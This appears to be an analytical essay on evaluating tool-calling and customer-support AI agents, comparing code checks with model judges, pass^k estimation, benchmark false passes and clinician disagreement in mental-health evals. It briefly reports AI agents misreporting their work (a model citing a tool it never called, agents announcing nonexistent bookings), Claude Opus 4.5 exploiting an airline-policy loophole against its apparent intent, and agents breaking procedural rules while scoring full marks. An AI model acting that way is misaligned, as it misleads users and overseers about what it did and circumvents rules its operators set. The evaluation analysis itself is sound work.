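Llama 3.1 8B called a tool for almost everything and often ignored the results, yet it would rank above Qwen3.5-9B on a test that only checked whether the model called a tool when it needed one.

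All models except the two Llama models made unneeded calls on at most 1.6% of tasks. The system prompt for finance tells the model to answer conceptual questions directly and lists typical wordings, such as "Explain X" and "how does X work". The low rates therefore mostly show that the models can follow a clear rule on easy cases, not that newer models have solved over-triggering. When Wu and colleagues used counterfactual labels instead, GPT-5.5 misjudged its need for a tool in both directions.

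Skipping was much more common, but the label includes refusals and makes no exception for follow-up questions, even though the finance prompt tells the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. The missing exception probably affects few tasks, because they name specific companies, drugs and so on. Calling the wrong tool may matter more, because the raters had different rules for it.

### Where the rule and the judges disagree

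ToolFailBench judges each response by majority vote among a code check and two model judges. The code check looks for an executed tool call and for the expected value in the answer. It can fail a good answer that expresses the value differently, for example "5h 47m" when the tool returned "347 minutes", and the model judges are meant to catch such errors. On average, models used the tool properly on 71.1% of tasks according to the code check and 75.0% according to the majority vote.

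Soni measures agreement with kappa, which adjusts for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two judges had a kappa of 0.77 with each other, and 0.65 and 0.66 with the code. They agreed with each other against the code in 8.4% of cases. One judge found proper tool use about six percentage points more often than the other. Soni reports no comparison with human verdicts.

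Some of the disagreement arises because the code and the judges define a skipped tool differently. As Soni describes it, the code counts a tool as skipped if the model executed no call. Under their instructions, the judges also count a call to the wrong tool as a skip. The two judges can outvote the code, so some of the "skips" in the table may be calls to the wrong tool. A developer would need a different fix for those than for answers from memory.

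For unneeded calls, the raters agreed on 95% of verdicts but had a kappa of only 0.23. Soni attributes the low kappa to how rare such calls are, which is consistent with the figures. If nearly every verdict is "no unneeded call", raters agree about 93.5% of the time by chance, and 95% is barely better. No judge is needed to decide whether the model made a call, because the transcript shows it and judges' votes can only add errors. Judges are useful for deciding whether an answer reflects the tool's result.

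A model's answer can wrongly suggest that it called a tool. Soni left glm-4-9b out of the main comparison because it executed no tool calls on the tasks that needed them. In several cases it still gave plausible figures and named a tool as their source.

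## Customer-support conversations checked by rules and by judges

A support conversation usually involves several tool calls, but the company often wants a single verdict on all of it. Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund on a broken lamp. The assistant has to confirm who the customer is, find the order, refund the right amount and explain what it did. Code can check:

- whether the assistant called the tools it needed, such as the identity check and the refund
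- whether it avoided tools it should not have used, such as one that closes the customer's account
- whether the inputs were right, for example order 4417 and an amount of at most $100
- whether the shop's database ended in the right state, with one refund recorded and nothing else changed

Anthropic combines most of these in a sample eval for refunds. It requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message, and then checks the database for a processed refund. The database check is useful because an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists.

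### Comparing the final database with the right one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores conversations mainly by the final state of the database. One language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, following private instructions about what the customer wants. The model being tested plays the agent, with tools for reading and changing the database and a written policy to follow. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the state an annotator marked as the goal. Some tasks also require the agent's replies to contain certain text.

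Checking the final state lets the agent look things up in any order and ask any questions. Anthropic recommends this over checking for an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes the designers didn't anticipate. But it only works if each task has one right final state, so the customer's instructions have to settle every choice. If a customer would accept a blue or a black lamp but the label contains the blue one, an agent that sends the black one fails.

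The check also has a high false-pass rate. If the agent should refuse a refund, for example, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that prints out all the data does slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%, because the text required in the reply is sometimes as short as "4". A model that scores 50% on the airline tasks is therefore only 12 percentage points ahead of an agent that does nothing.

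The final database also doesn't show what steps the agent took. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on a later version of the benchmark, and found that it broke at least one procedural rule in 48. Some of these violations matter more than others. One common kind was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind. Another was skipping a required tool, which risks a wrong calculation.

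That later version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a technical-support setting where the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. Each task combines functions that break something, functions that fix it, and assertions about the final state, such as the phone's service being connected. Code combined these parts into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The code also confirmed that the fixes satisfy the assertions and that the problem persists until every fix is in place, so an agent that does nothing should fail all of these tasks.

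The simulated customer can still make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report that it had an error rate of 40% in the shop tasks, including 12% with critical errors. In technical support, the overall error rate was 16%, including 6% with critical errors. A good agent can presumably fail because the customer asked for the wrong thing.

### When the agent finds a loophole

In one of the airline tasks, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the correct response according to the label is to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead offered to upgrade the customer first and then move the flight, because the policy let any customer change cabin class and let passengers in other classes change their flights. This cost the customer more money but got them the flight they wanted, and the model failed the check.

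It is debatable whether this was a false fail. The launch post calls the solution legitimate, and Anthropic's later post on evals calls it better for the user. But the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's test results, describes this and another loophole, cancelling the booking and making a new one, as conflicting with the apparent intent of the policy. A customer would probably pass the response, but the airline's manager might not. The task therefore doesn't meet Anthropic's own standard that two experts should independently reach the same verdict.

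A developer can fix this by changing either the label or the policy. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy said explicitly that it was meant to prevent any route to a change. The company also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks and submitted it to the benchmark's developers:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
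| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tied on the original tasks and about ten points apart on the corrected ones. The corrections also fixed problems with the setup and grading, so the loopholes may account for only part of the change. An outside check of the new labels would be useful, since Anthropic's own models gained from them. In the system card, Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

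Developers can look for such labels by reading failed conversations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 to do this and gave each model the transcript, the policy and the answer key. The models were told to blame the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the user wanted. By that standard, the failure over the upgrade would probably be the benchmark's fault, because the upgrade broke no explicit rule.

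### When every expected call must match

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's tool calls instead of the final database. Its 525 tasks cover services such as flights, hotels and restaurants, alone and in combination. A conversation passes only if the agent called every expected tool, supplied every expected input and exactly reproduced the output of every expected call.

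This rule's weaknesses are roughly the opposite of τ-bench's. An agent that finds the right hotel through a different search can fail, because its search returned different results. But the rule checks only for missing calls and inputs, so an agent that booked the right hotel and then a second, unwanted one could still pass, though comparing databases would catch the extra booking.

Winata and colleagues also had a model judge rate each conversation from 1 to 5. Some of the results were:

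| Model | Passed at least one of three runs | Passed all three runs | Judge: helpfulness | Judge: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 41.1% | 4.95 | 4.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 4.81 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.4% | 7.2% | 4.38 | 4.74 |

The judge gave nearly full marks to models that usually failed the check. Its ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings on 60 conversations (0.53 for helpfulness and 0.46 for coherence), but ratings this close to the maximum make it hard to tell good models apart. The judge and the simulated customer were both Gemma 4 models, which may have helped the Gemma models.

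No model passed any task that combined eight or eleven services. This is partly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of calls. An agent that gets each call right 97% of the time, independently, would get every call right in 54% of 20-call conversations but only 16% of 60-call conversations. The researchers also made these ten tasks deliberately abstract, so that the agent had to resolve ambiguity, but accepted only one resolution. Anthropic warns that when strong models never pass a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. Someone should read these transcripts before concluding that the models can't do the work.

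### Estimating pass^k

The shop wants every refund conversation to go well, so pass^k (all *k* attempts at a case pass) is more useful here than the chance that at least one does. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure with τ-bench. If a model passes a case in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all groups of *k* runs in which every run passed.

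Say a model passes 6 of 8 runs and *k* is 3. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight runs, and 20 ways to choose three of the six that passed, so the estimate is 20/56, or about 0.36. Cubing the pass rate of 75% gives 0.42 instead.

The formula and cubing give different results because the formula never uses the same run twice. It is equivalent to multiplying 6/8 by 5/7 by 4/6, while cubing multiplies 6/8 by 6/8 by 6/8. Cubing would be right if the model's true pass rate were known to be 75%, as for the agent in Anthropic's example. But 6 out of 8 is only an estimate, and cubing an estimate gives an answer that is too high on average. If the true rate is 75%, one extra pass in eight runs raises the cubed figure from 0.42 to 0.67, while one fewer lowers it only to 0.24. Over many sets of eight runs, the cubed figures would average 0.47, while the formula's estimates would average the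 correct 0.42.

The difference shrinks with more runs. For 75 passes in 100 runs, both methods give about 0.42.

Developers should also calculate pass^k for each case before averaging, because cubing the average pass rate over all cases to get pass^3 can instead give a figure that is much too low. If a model always passes one case and passes another half the time, its average pass rate is 75%, which again gives 0.42 when cubed. But its pass^3 is 1 on the first case and 0.125 on the second, an average of 0.56.

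*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) gave agents three related requests per conversation. The best agent resolved 69.6% of requests and completed 39.8% of conversations. If each request had independently had a 69.6% chance of success, the agent would have completed about 34% of them, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in the same conversations.

A high pass^k doesn't show that an agent is good if the check is weak. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks for every value of *k*, because its result on each task never changes.

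### Three rules and five judges

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored the same conversations with both code and model judges. The researchers, from the business communications company Dialpad, based their scenarios on workflows extracted from about 350,000 real support transcripts. They tested 17 models on 500 scenarios, with one language model playing the customer and another simulating the tools.

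The code applied three rules. The agent had to call every tool the scenario required, and it had to recover if it called a tool that wasn't available. The conversation also had to reach an end, such as a resolution or a transfer to a person.

Five model judges then scored each conversation separately. To pass with a given judge, a conversation had to pass the three rules and end in success, an appropriate transfer or an appropriate out-of-scope outcome. The judge also had to find no invented action and give the conversation at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for respecting the company's restrictions.

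| Model | Passed the rules | Strictest judge | Most lenient judge | Mean of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 33.8% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 25.0% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 21.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.0% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Someone choosing a model by the rules alone would pick Ministral 8B over Qwen3.5-9B, although all five judges passed Qwen about twice as often. Laskar and colleagues point out that the rules can't check whether the agent followed policy, whether it was right to refuse or transfer a request, or how clear and efficient the conversation was.

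Code could also check more than these three rules do. The rules don't check the inputs to the tools or the final state, so an agent that refunded the wrong order could pass all three. Each scenario specified a target state, and comparing it with the actual result might have closed some of the gap between the rules' pass rate and the judges', although the simulated tools may not have recorded the state reliably enough. The judges' pass rate could not have been higher than the rules', because any conversation that broke a rule also failed with the judges.

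It isn't clear how far to trust the judges either. They agreed on 84.2% of verdicts on average, but because most conversations failed, they would have agreed on about two thirds by chance, and the average kappa was only 0.524. They mostly agreed on which models were better, and all five ranked GPT-5.4 first, but its pass rate ranged from a third to well over half depending on the judge. The study has no human verdicts to show which pass rate is most accurate.

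The scenarios probably weren't impossible, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-5.5 could get through, after Claude Opus 4.5 had rated the resulting conversations. This suggests that the low pass rates reflect real failures or strict judges, but the selection could also have favoured models that handle conversations the way GPT-5.5 does.

### The case against judges

In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) argues for replacing model judges with code when an agent works with company records. A judge that reads an answer can't tell whether the agent looked in the right places or was allowed to read what it found. Flynt argues that if a developer writes this information down in a form that a judge could use reliably, code can check it directly.

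GroundEval records an agent's run and drafts a contract from it, which a person then corrects. The contract lists what the agent must check and which records it may use. Code gives each run one score for its answer and another for its trajectory, meaning the searches it made and the records it opened. There are three kinds of question:

- Did something happen, such as somebody writing a report on an incident? An agent that answers "no" must have looked where the report would be.
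- Could a particular employee have known something by a certain date? The agent may use only records that this employee could open at the time.
- Would one event have happened without another? The agent must find a recorded link between the two.

The weights vary, and for the first kind, the answer counts for 30% and the trajectory for 70%. The total is then multiplied by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the rate at which the agent broke access or date limits. An agent with a violation rate of 50% keeps a quarter of its score.

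In the paper's main example, the agent had to find out whether a page existed on the company's internal wiki. The page did exist, but the agent said it didn't and never opened it. Two model judges rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85, while GroundEval gave it an answer score of 0.

This is a weak argument against judges, because they saw only the question and the agent's reply, without the record of its searches or the right answer. A human expert given the same two texts might have been fooled too. The score of 0 also didn't require any analysis of the trajectory, since the agent gave the wrong answer and a check with a yes-or-no label would have caught it.

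Flynt's more interesting concern is that an agent can reach the right answer by invalid means, such as opening a file it shouldn't have. None of the paper's three worked examples shows this, because the agent's answer was wrong in all of them. The concern is still reasonable, and it resembles the problem on τ²-bench, where agents got full marks despite breaking procedures. But GroundEval's published results don't show how often agents reach right answers by invalid means.

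The evidence comes from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answering 96 questions about a simulated company. The company has 72 people and a complete log of 22,530 events over 60 days, so code can derive every label. A real company has no complete log, so an incident report that nobody can find may still exist in someone's private notes.

Labels derived this way can also differ from what people mean by the question. One question was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The label is "no" because Patty's role had no access to meeting transcripts. The agent answered "yes" because Patty had attended a meeting with both of them. Attending that meeting doesn't prove Patty knew about the discussion, but people learn things in meetings, and the label is based only on access to files. The paper has no human check of such labels.

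Deterministic scoring can also contain mistakes. The paper reports seven access violations in Patty's case, yet the final score of 0.230 equals 60% of the trajectory score of 0.384, with no penalty for the violations.

### Giving code and judges different jobs

Many evaluations use both code and judges, but the code may decide very few cases. ToolTurns has a code check that can fail a request before the judge sees it, but this check decided only 20 of 70,740 cases, so the scores are almost entirely the judge's verdicts.

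*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking more evenly between rules and judges. It tests the language model inside phone agents. The model reads a transcript of the caller's words and decides what to say and which tools to call. The 490 scenarios cover seven languages. The simulated tools respond to their inputs, so a wrong account number produces an error that the model must handle.

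Code checks the tool calls, including their inputs, their order and whether the model made any forbidden ones. One judge assesses what code can't easily determine from the calls, such as whether the caller gave consent or whether the agent claimed a success that the tool didn't report. A second judge rates the conversation without knowing the task. Mishra and colleagues separate the graders so that a fluent conversation can't affect the verdict on the tool calls, and knowledge of the intended outcome can't affect the rating of the conversation.

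Neither judge can change the code's verdict, whereas in ToolFailBench two judges could outvote the code. The judges must cite specific messages or tool results, and code confirms that these exist. A judge that reports a broken instruction must quote it exactly. This prevents invented evidence, but a judge can still misread a real message.

The benchmark gives partial credit, and some of the average scores out of 100 were:

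| Model | Tool calls (code) | Scenario rules (judge) | Conversation (judge) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Electron | 70.8 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.3 | 64.8 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.2 | 62.2 | 36.3 | 49.5 |

Six of the seven models tested were within 6.4 points of each other at choosing the right tool, but their overall scores differed by up to 24.4 points. GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without saying anything, leaving the caller in silence. In 43 of 60 Hindi conversations, Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin letters, which a Hindi speech program can't read out properly. Code could detect both faults, so developers who discover such a fault through a judge can often write a check for it.

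GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall but only fifth of seven on the code's checks. It may have found good solutions that didn't match the expected calls, or the judge may have been too generous to it. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the scenarios, which could have given it an advantage. Someone would have to read the conversations where the code and the judge disagree to find out.

Mishra and colleagues tested the judges on nine pairs of conversations that differed in a single planted fault, such as a missing consent or a made-up success. The judges gave all the expected verdicts on the four pairs about the task, and in the other five the planted fault lowered the rating it was meant to lower. This shows that the judges notice clear faults in isolation. The researchers haven't yet compared the judges with people who don't know which model they are rating, so the scores in the two judged columns remain the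 opinion of one model, Claude Opus 5.

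## Sensitive conversations labelled by clinicians who disagree

Several of the customer-support tests had no human verdicts to check their model judges against. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI collected verdicts from clinicians, who often disagreed with each other.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of a response the company considers good. A user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and asks how to make it stop. ChatGPT replies that no outside force can do this, offers exercises to calm the panic, suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, mentions the American crisis line 988, and asks what feels most frightening. Code can confirm that "988" appears in the reply, but it can't settle a disagreement between clinicians about whether the reply is good. One clinician might approve, while another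 might think that flatly contradicting a frightened person will end the conversation, or that the crisis line should have come first.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal responses or advised on the approach, and others rated the models' responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. OpenAI doesn't report how many clinicians rated responses, or how many saw each one.

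### Clinicians' verdicts and automated scores

The largest improvements in OpenAI's report are compliance rates, and these did not come from the clinicians. They came from automated evaluations, which according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) use language models as graders. Each automated score covers more than 1,000 conversations:

| Conversations about | Clinicians: drop in undesired responses from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5 | Number reviewed by clinicians | Automated score: GPT-5 of August 2025 | Automated score: new GPT-5 of October 2025 |
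|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 677 | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 507 | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the graders compared it with the previous GPT-5, so we can't directly check one set of results against the other. OpenAI also gives the clinicians' results only as relative reductions, so a 39% drop could mean that undesired responses fell from 80% to 49% or from 20% to 12%.

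It is also unclear how good a response has to be to pass. OpenAI's report describes the automated scores as compliance with its "desired behaviors". The addendum gives almost the same numbers for psychosis and emotional reliance, but defines them as the share of responses without disallowed content. A response that said only "I'm sorry you're going through that" would contain no disallowed content, but few clinicians would call it a good answer to the user who feared the aircraft.

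OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. It therefore built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting scores. As with canvas, this also makes a large improvement weak evidence about ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimates that the update cut non-compliant responses in recent real traffic by 65% for the first two topics and about 80% for emotional reliance.

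### The scores after October 2025

Sixteen days after the earlier addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) scored the same August model at 68.8% on emotional reliance, up from 50.7%. Presumably the test or the grader had changed.

In March 2026, with GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user keeps up a long conversation and reacts to the model's replies. The self-harm scores for two models have since moved a lot between system cards:

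| System card | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 91.1% | – |
| May 2026 | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| August 2026 | 81.6% | 83.9% |

The May figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Both scores were lower in August, and the models' ranking reversed. The August card warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. To tell whether a new model is better, they need scores for both models from the same card.

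On that card, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on mental health, 96.1% on emotional reliance and 90.1% on self-harm. The self-harm score was significantly lower than the previous model's 96.7%, though OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well in September as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

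OpenAI defines these scores as the share of the assistant's messages that break no safety policy. If each message independently had a 98.1% chance of complying, 68% of conversations with 20 assistant messages would contain no violation. Violations probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make that figure higher. Someone deciding whether the model is safe for a vulnerable user would also want to know the share of conversations with no violation.

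The mental-health results in the May, August and September cards don't come with any verdicts from clinicians.

### How much agreement is 75%?

In the October 2025 report, OpenAI says clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. It calls this "fair" reliability.

Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa, the measure Soni used for the judges in ToolFailBench, takes into account. Suppose two clinicians rate the same 200 responses. Each accepts 140 of them (70%), and they agree on 150 (75%):

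| | Clinician B accepts | Clinician B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A accepts** | 115 | 25 |
| **Clinician A rejects** | 25 | 35 |

If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares that each clinician accepts, unrelated verdicts would agree at the rate

$$p_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B) = 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

The kappa formula then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.40$$

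Landis and Koch proposed a scale in 1977 that many researchers still use, on which a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". OpenAI's word would fit this example, but the company doesn't report a kappa or mention a scale. Of the 60 responses that Clinician A rejects in the table, Clinician B rejects only 35.

Kappa also depends on what share of responses the clinicians accept. If each accepted half, 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.50. If each accepted 85%, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.02. OpenAI doesn't give the acceptance rate, so outsiders can't tell whether agreement of 71% to 77% is moderate or hardly better than chance.

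Two clinicians disagree on roughly one response in four, so the set falls well short of Anthropic's standard that two experts should independently agree. But OpenAI picked difficult conversations, and agreement on ordinary ones may be higher. Anthropic also accepts in its post that experts may disagree when judging some kinds of work, for example on whether a research report is comprehensive.

The standard is most useful for finding vague instructions. If clinicians disagree because the rating guide doesn't specify whether a reply must name a crisis line, someone can fix the guide. But the standard is a poor reason to discard a conversation that clinicians disagree about even though they understand the guide, because distressed users will keep having such conversations.

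### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose for now that every response really is acceptable or unacceptable, and that a labeller gets this wrong at random with probability $e$. If a share $a$ of a model's responses are acceptable, a response can pass in two ways. It can be acceptable and have a correct label, or be unacceptable and have a wrong one. The observed pass rate is therefore

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

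With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. Models that are right 95% and 90% of the time score 86% and 82%, so a five-point difference shrinks to four. The same calculation applies to stored labels for a yes-or-no behaviour such as searching the web, because a wrong decision matches a wrong label.

The clinicians' agreement gives a rough estimate of $e$. If two clinicians make independent errors at the same rate, the probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 71% to 77% implies that each clinician is wrong on 13% to 18% of responses, so a perfect model would score only 82% to 87% against one clinician's verdicts. At 75% agreement, measured differences between models are about 30% smaller than the true differences, and developers need at least twice as many responses to detect them.

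OpenAI's automated scores of 92% and 97% are above this ceiling, which is possible because a grader following one written guide can be more consistent than a group of clinicians. But the 97% then measures compliance with OpenAI's guide, and any one clinician would probably reject more than 3% of the same responses.

Label errors also make improvements look smaller. Suppose the true rate of undesired responses fell from 50% to 10%, a reduction of 80%. Clinicians who were wrong 15% of the time would record a fall from 50% to 22%, a reduction of 56%. The true improvement over GPT-4o could therefore be larger than the 39% to 52% that OpenAI reports.

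All of this assumes that errors are random, but they often aren't. A very cautious clinician might reject 20% of acceptable responses and never accept a bad one. A perfect model would then score 80%, and a model that gives acceptable responses 90% of the time would score 72%.

Label errors are a bigger problem when their rate differs between models. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 90%. Labellers make random errors on 10% of the first model's responses, so it scores 82%. The second model writes so warmly and confidently that labellers accept all of its good responses and half of its bad ones, so it scores 95%. Collecting more labels from the same people would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion that the second model is better.

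Agreement can't reveal mistakes that the labellers share. If every clinician learned the same outdated advice, they would agree and all be wrong. A model trained on these clinicians' verdicts could learn the same mistakes and score above the ceiling that the formula gives for a perfect model.

### What to do with contested responses

In the example with 200 responses, the clinicians disagree on 50. The pass rate depends heavily on what the developers do with those 50:

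| Treatment of the 50 contested responses | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 57.5% |
| Count each as half a pass | 70% |
| Drop them | 76.7% |
| Let a third clinician decide | Between 57.5% and 82.5% |
| Count them as passes | 82.5% |

The model and the verdicts are the same in every row, so a pass rate based on expert labels is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for handling disagreements. OpenAI's report doesn't give the rule it used for the clinicians' results.

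Asking a third clinician and taking the majority vote works well against random mistakes. If each clinician is wrong 15% of the time, independently, the majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time. The method is unreliable when clinicians hold different views. If 60% of all clinicians would accept a certain response, three chosen at random would still reject it by majority about 35% of the time, so the label depends largely on which clinicians were asked.

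In adjudication, a senior clinician decides the contested cases, or the original two discuss them until they agree. This is slow, but it can produce written reasons that the team can add to the guide. With a senior clinician deciding, one person's opinion may set the labels for a quarter of the set. Discussion has a similar problem if the more senior or more stubborn clinician usually wins.

Dropping the cases that clinicians disagree on makes the remaining labels much more accurate. With the same 15% error rate, only about 3% of the labels that two clinicians agree on would be wrong. But the score then excludes the disputed cases, just as Cheng and colleagues' test of stale answers excluded the uncertain ones. Developers who drop cases should at least report how many they dropped and how the model behaved on them.

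An "either is acceptable" label suits decisions where both options are fine, such as whether to open a canvas for a short email. Labellers should be able to choose it themselves, because a yes-or-no form records the same disagreement whether two people each find the other's choice acceptable or each think it dangerous. If one clinician thinks a reply could push somebody towards suicide, it seems reckless to pass it because a colleague accepted it. In conversations like this, a team might reasonably require both clinicians to accept a reply, even though some good replies will then fail.

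Developers can also score each response by the share of clinicians who accept it. If three of five accept a response, it gets 0.6, and the model's score is the average across its responses. This distinguishes a response that everyone accepts from one that barely gets a majority. However, several clinicians have to judge each response, and they have to judge a new set of responses for each new model.

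Storing each labeller's answer for a conversation makes it easier to reuse their disagreement in scoring. If four of five labellers want the model to call a crisis tool, calling it scores 0.8 and not calling it scores 0.2. No model can score above 0.8 on that case, so developers should compare a model's total with the best achievable total instead of with 100%.

### When disagreement is information

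Anthropic warns that ambiguity in a task "becomes noise in metrics", while OpenAI says that measuring disagreement helps it understand where professional opinions differ. Both can be right, because clinicians disagree for different reasons. One may have misread a long conversation, and another may have a considered view about how to respond to delusions.

Aroyo and Welty made the general case for the second view in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), arguing that it is a myth that each example has one correct label, and that disagreement among labellers can show that an example is ambiguous. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence followed from another. Disagreements often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context. The tasks in the third edition of Learning with Disagreements (2025), a research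 competition, were to predict the distribution of people's labels and to predict the labels that individual people gave.

This evidence comes from judgments about language, and it doesn't show how much of the clinicians' disagreement is noise. A team could find out by having the same clinicians rate some responses again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier verdicts. If clinicians often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise, or their standards have changed. If each clinician gives the same verdict twice but they still disagree with each other, they probably have a difference of opinion that more ratings won't remove.

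It would also help if clinicians explained their labels in writing. Clinicians in OpenAI's wider network have practised in 60 countries, and advice to call the emergency services may be sensible where an ambulance will come but risky where the police will come instead. If clinicians' labels differ by country, a single label settled by vote would hide that. The solution may be to state the user's country in the case, or to train the model to ask.

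The argument has a limit, because some disagreement is just error. A developer who treats every odd verdict as a valid perspective can never say that a response was wrong. A model also has to send one reply, so OpenAI still has to choose what ChatGPT should do when clinicians are split. The spread of votes doesn't help with that choice and mainly shows how many clinicians will object to it.

### Labels fixed in advance and checked by one psychologist

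In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) avoid most of these problems with a much smaller test of a narrower question. They compared two ways for a model to choose tools. In one, the model makes ordinary structured tool calls. In the other, it writes the name of every tool followed by "YES" or "NO". They tested ten models on 32 invented messages, half to a music venue's customer service and half to a mental-health assistant called Sage. Sage had eight tools, including some for safety interventions.

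The researchers decided which tools each message required before they ran any model. A trial passed only if the model chose exactly that set. Accuracy averaged 69.1% with structured calls and 87.5% with the written list.

These labels apply to messages, so code could score all 6,400 trials without anyone reading a reply. People probably also agree more easily on whether a message calls for a crisis tool than on whether a reply is good. But the check would pass a model that chose the right tool and then wrote something cruel.

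A licensed psychologist independently validated the labels that involved possible self-harm or a crisis. This was a sensible use of scarce expert time, because mistakes in those labels matter most. But one psychologist's labels can't provide an agreement rate between clinicians. They can look more reliable than OpenAI's, which had 71% to 77% agreement, only because disagreement wasn't measured.

Each message accounts for 200 trials, so one wrong label could change the overall accuracy by about three percentage points, or the accuracy for Sage alone by about six. Both methods used the same labels, which partly protects the comparison between them.

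Exact matching also requires high agreement on each tool. If two psychologists agreed on each of Sage's eight tools 95% of the time, independently of the other tools, they would choose the same set for only 66% of messages. The label-error formula also changes to approximately $a(1-e)$, because a model that chooses the wrong set is unlikely to match a wrong label by chance. A model with a true rate of 90% therefore scores about 81% when 10% of the labels are wrong.

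## A call-transfer check and criteria that change during labelling

Johnson, Pain and West could fix their labels in advance because they had invented the messages. A team labelling real conversations encounters situations that nobody planned for, and its idea of a good response often changes as it reads.

*Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes an attempt to label conversations quickly. Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evals, and Isaac Flath tried a new command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that designs an eval with the developer. They used conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant that answers callers and sometimes transfers them to a person.

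Claude suggested several possible failures and recommended starting with the rules for transferring calls. Husain and Flath accepted, as they expected most users would. Claude then put the conversations in a text file, asked them to skim it, and told them to report any wrong labels in the chat. The check it built gave each call one verdict based on four conditions:

- The assistant asks the caller to confirm the transfer exactly once.
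- It says nothing between the caller's consent and the transfer.
- It says nothing during or after the transfer.
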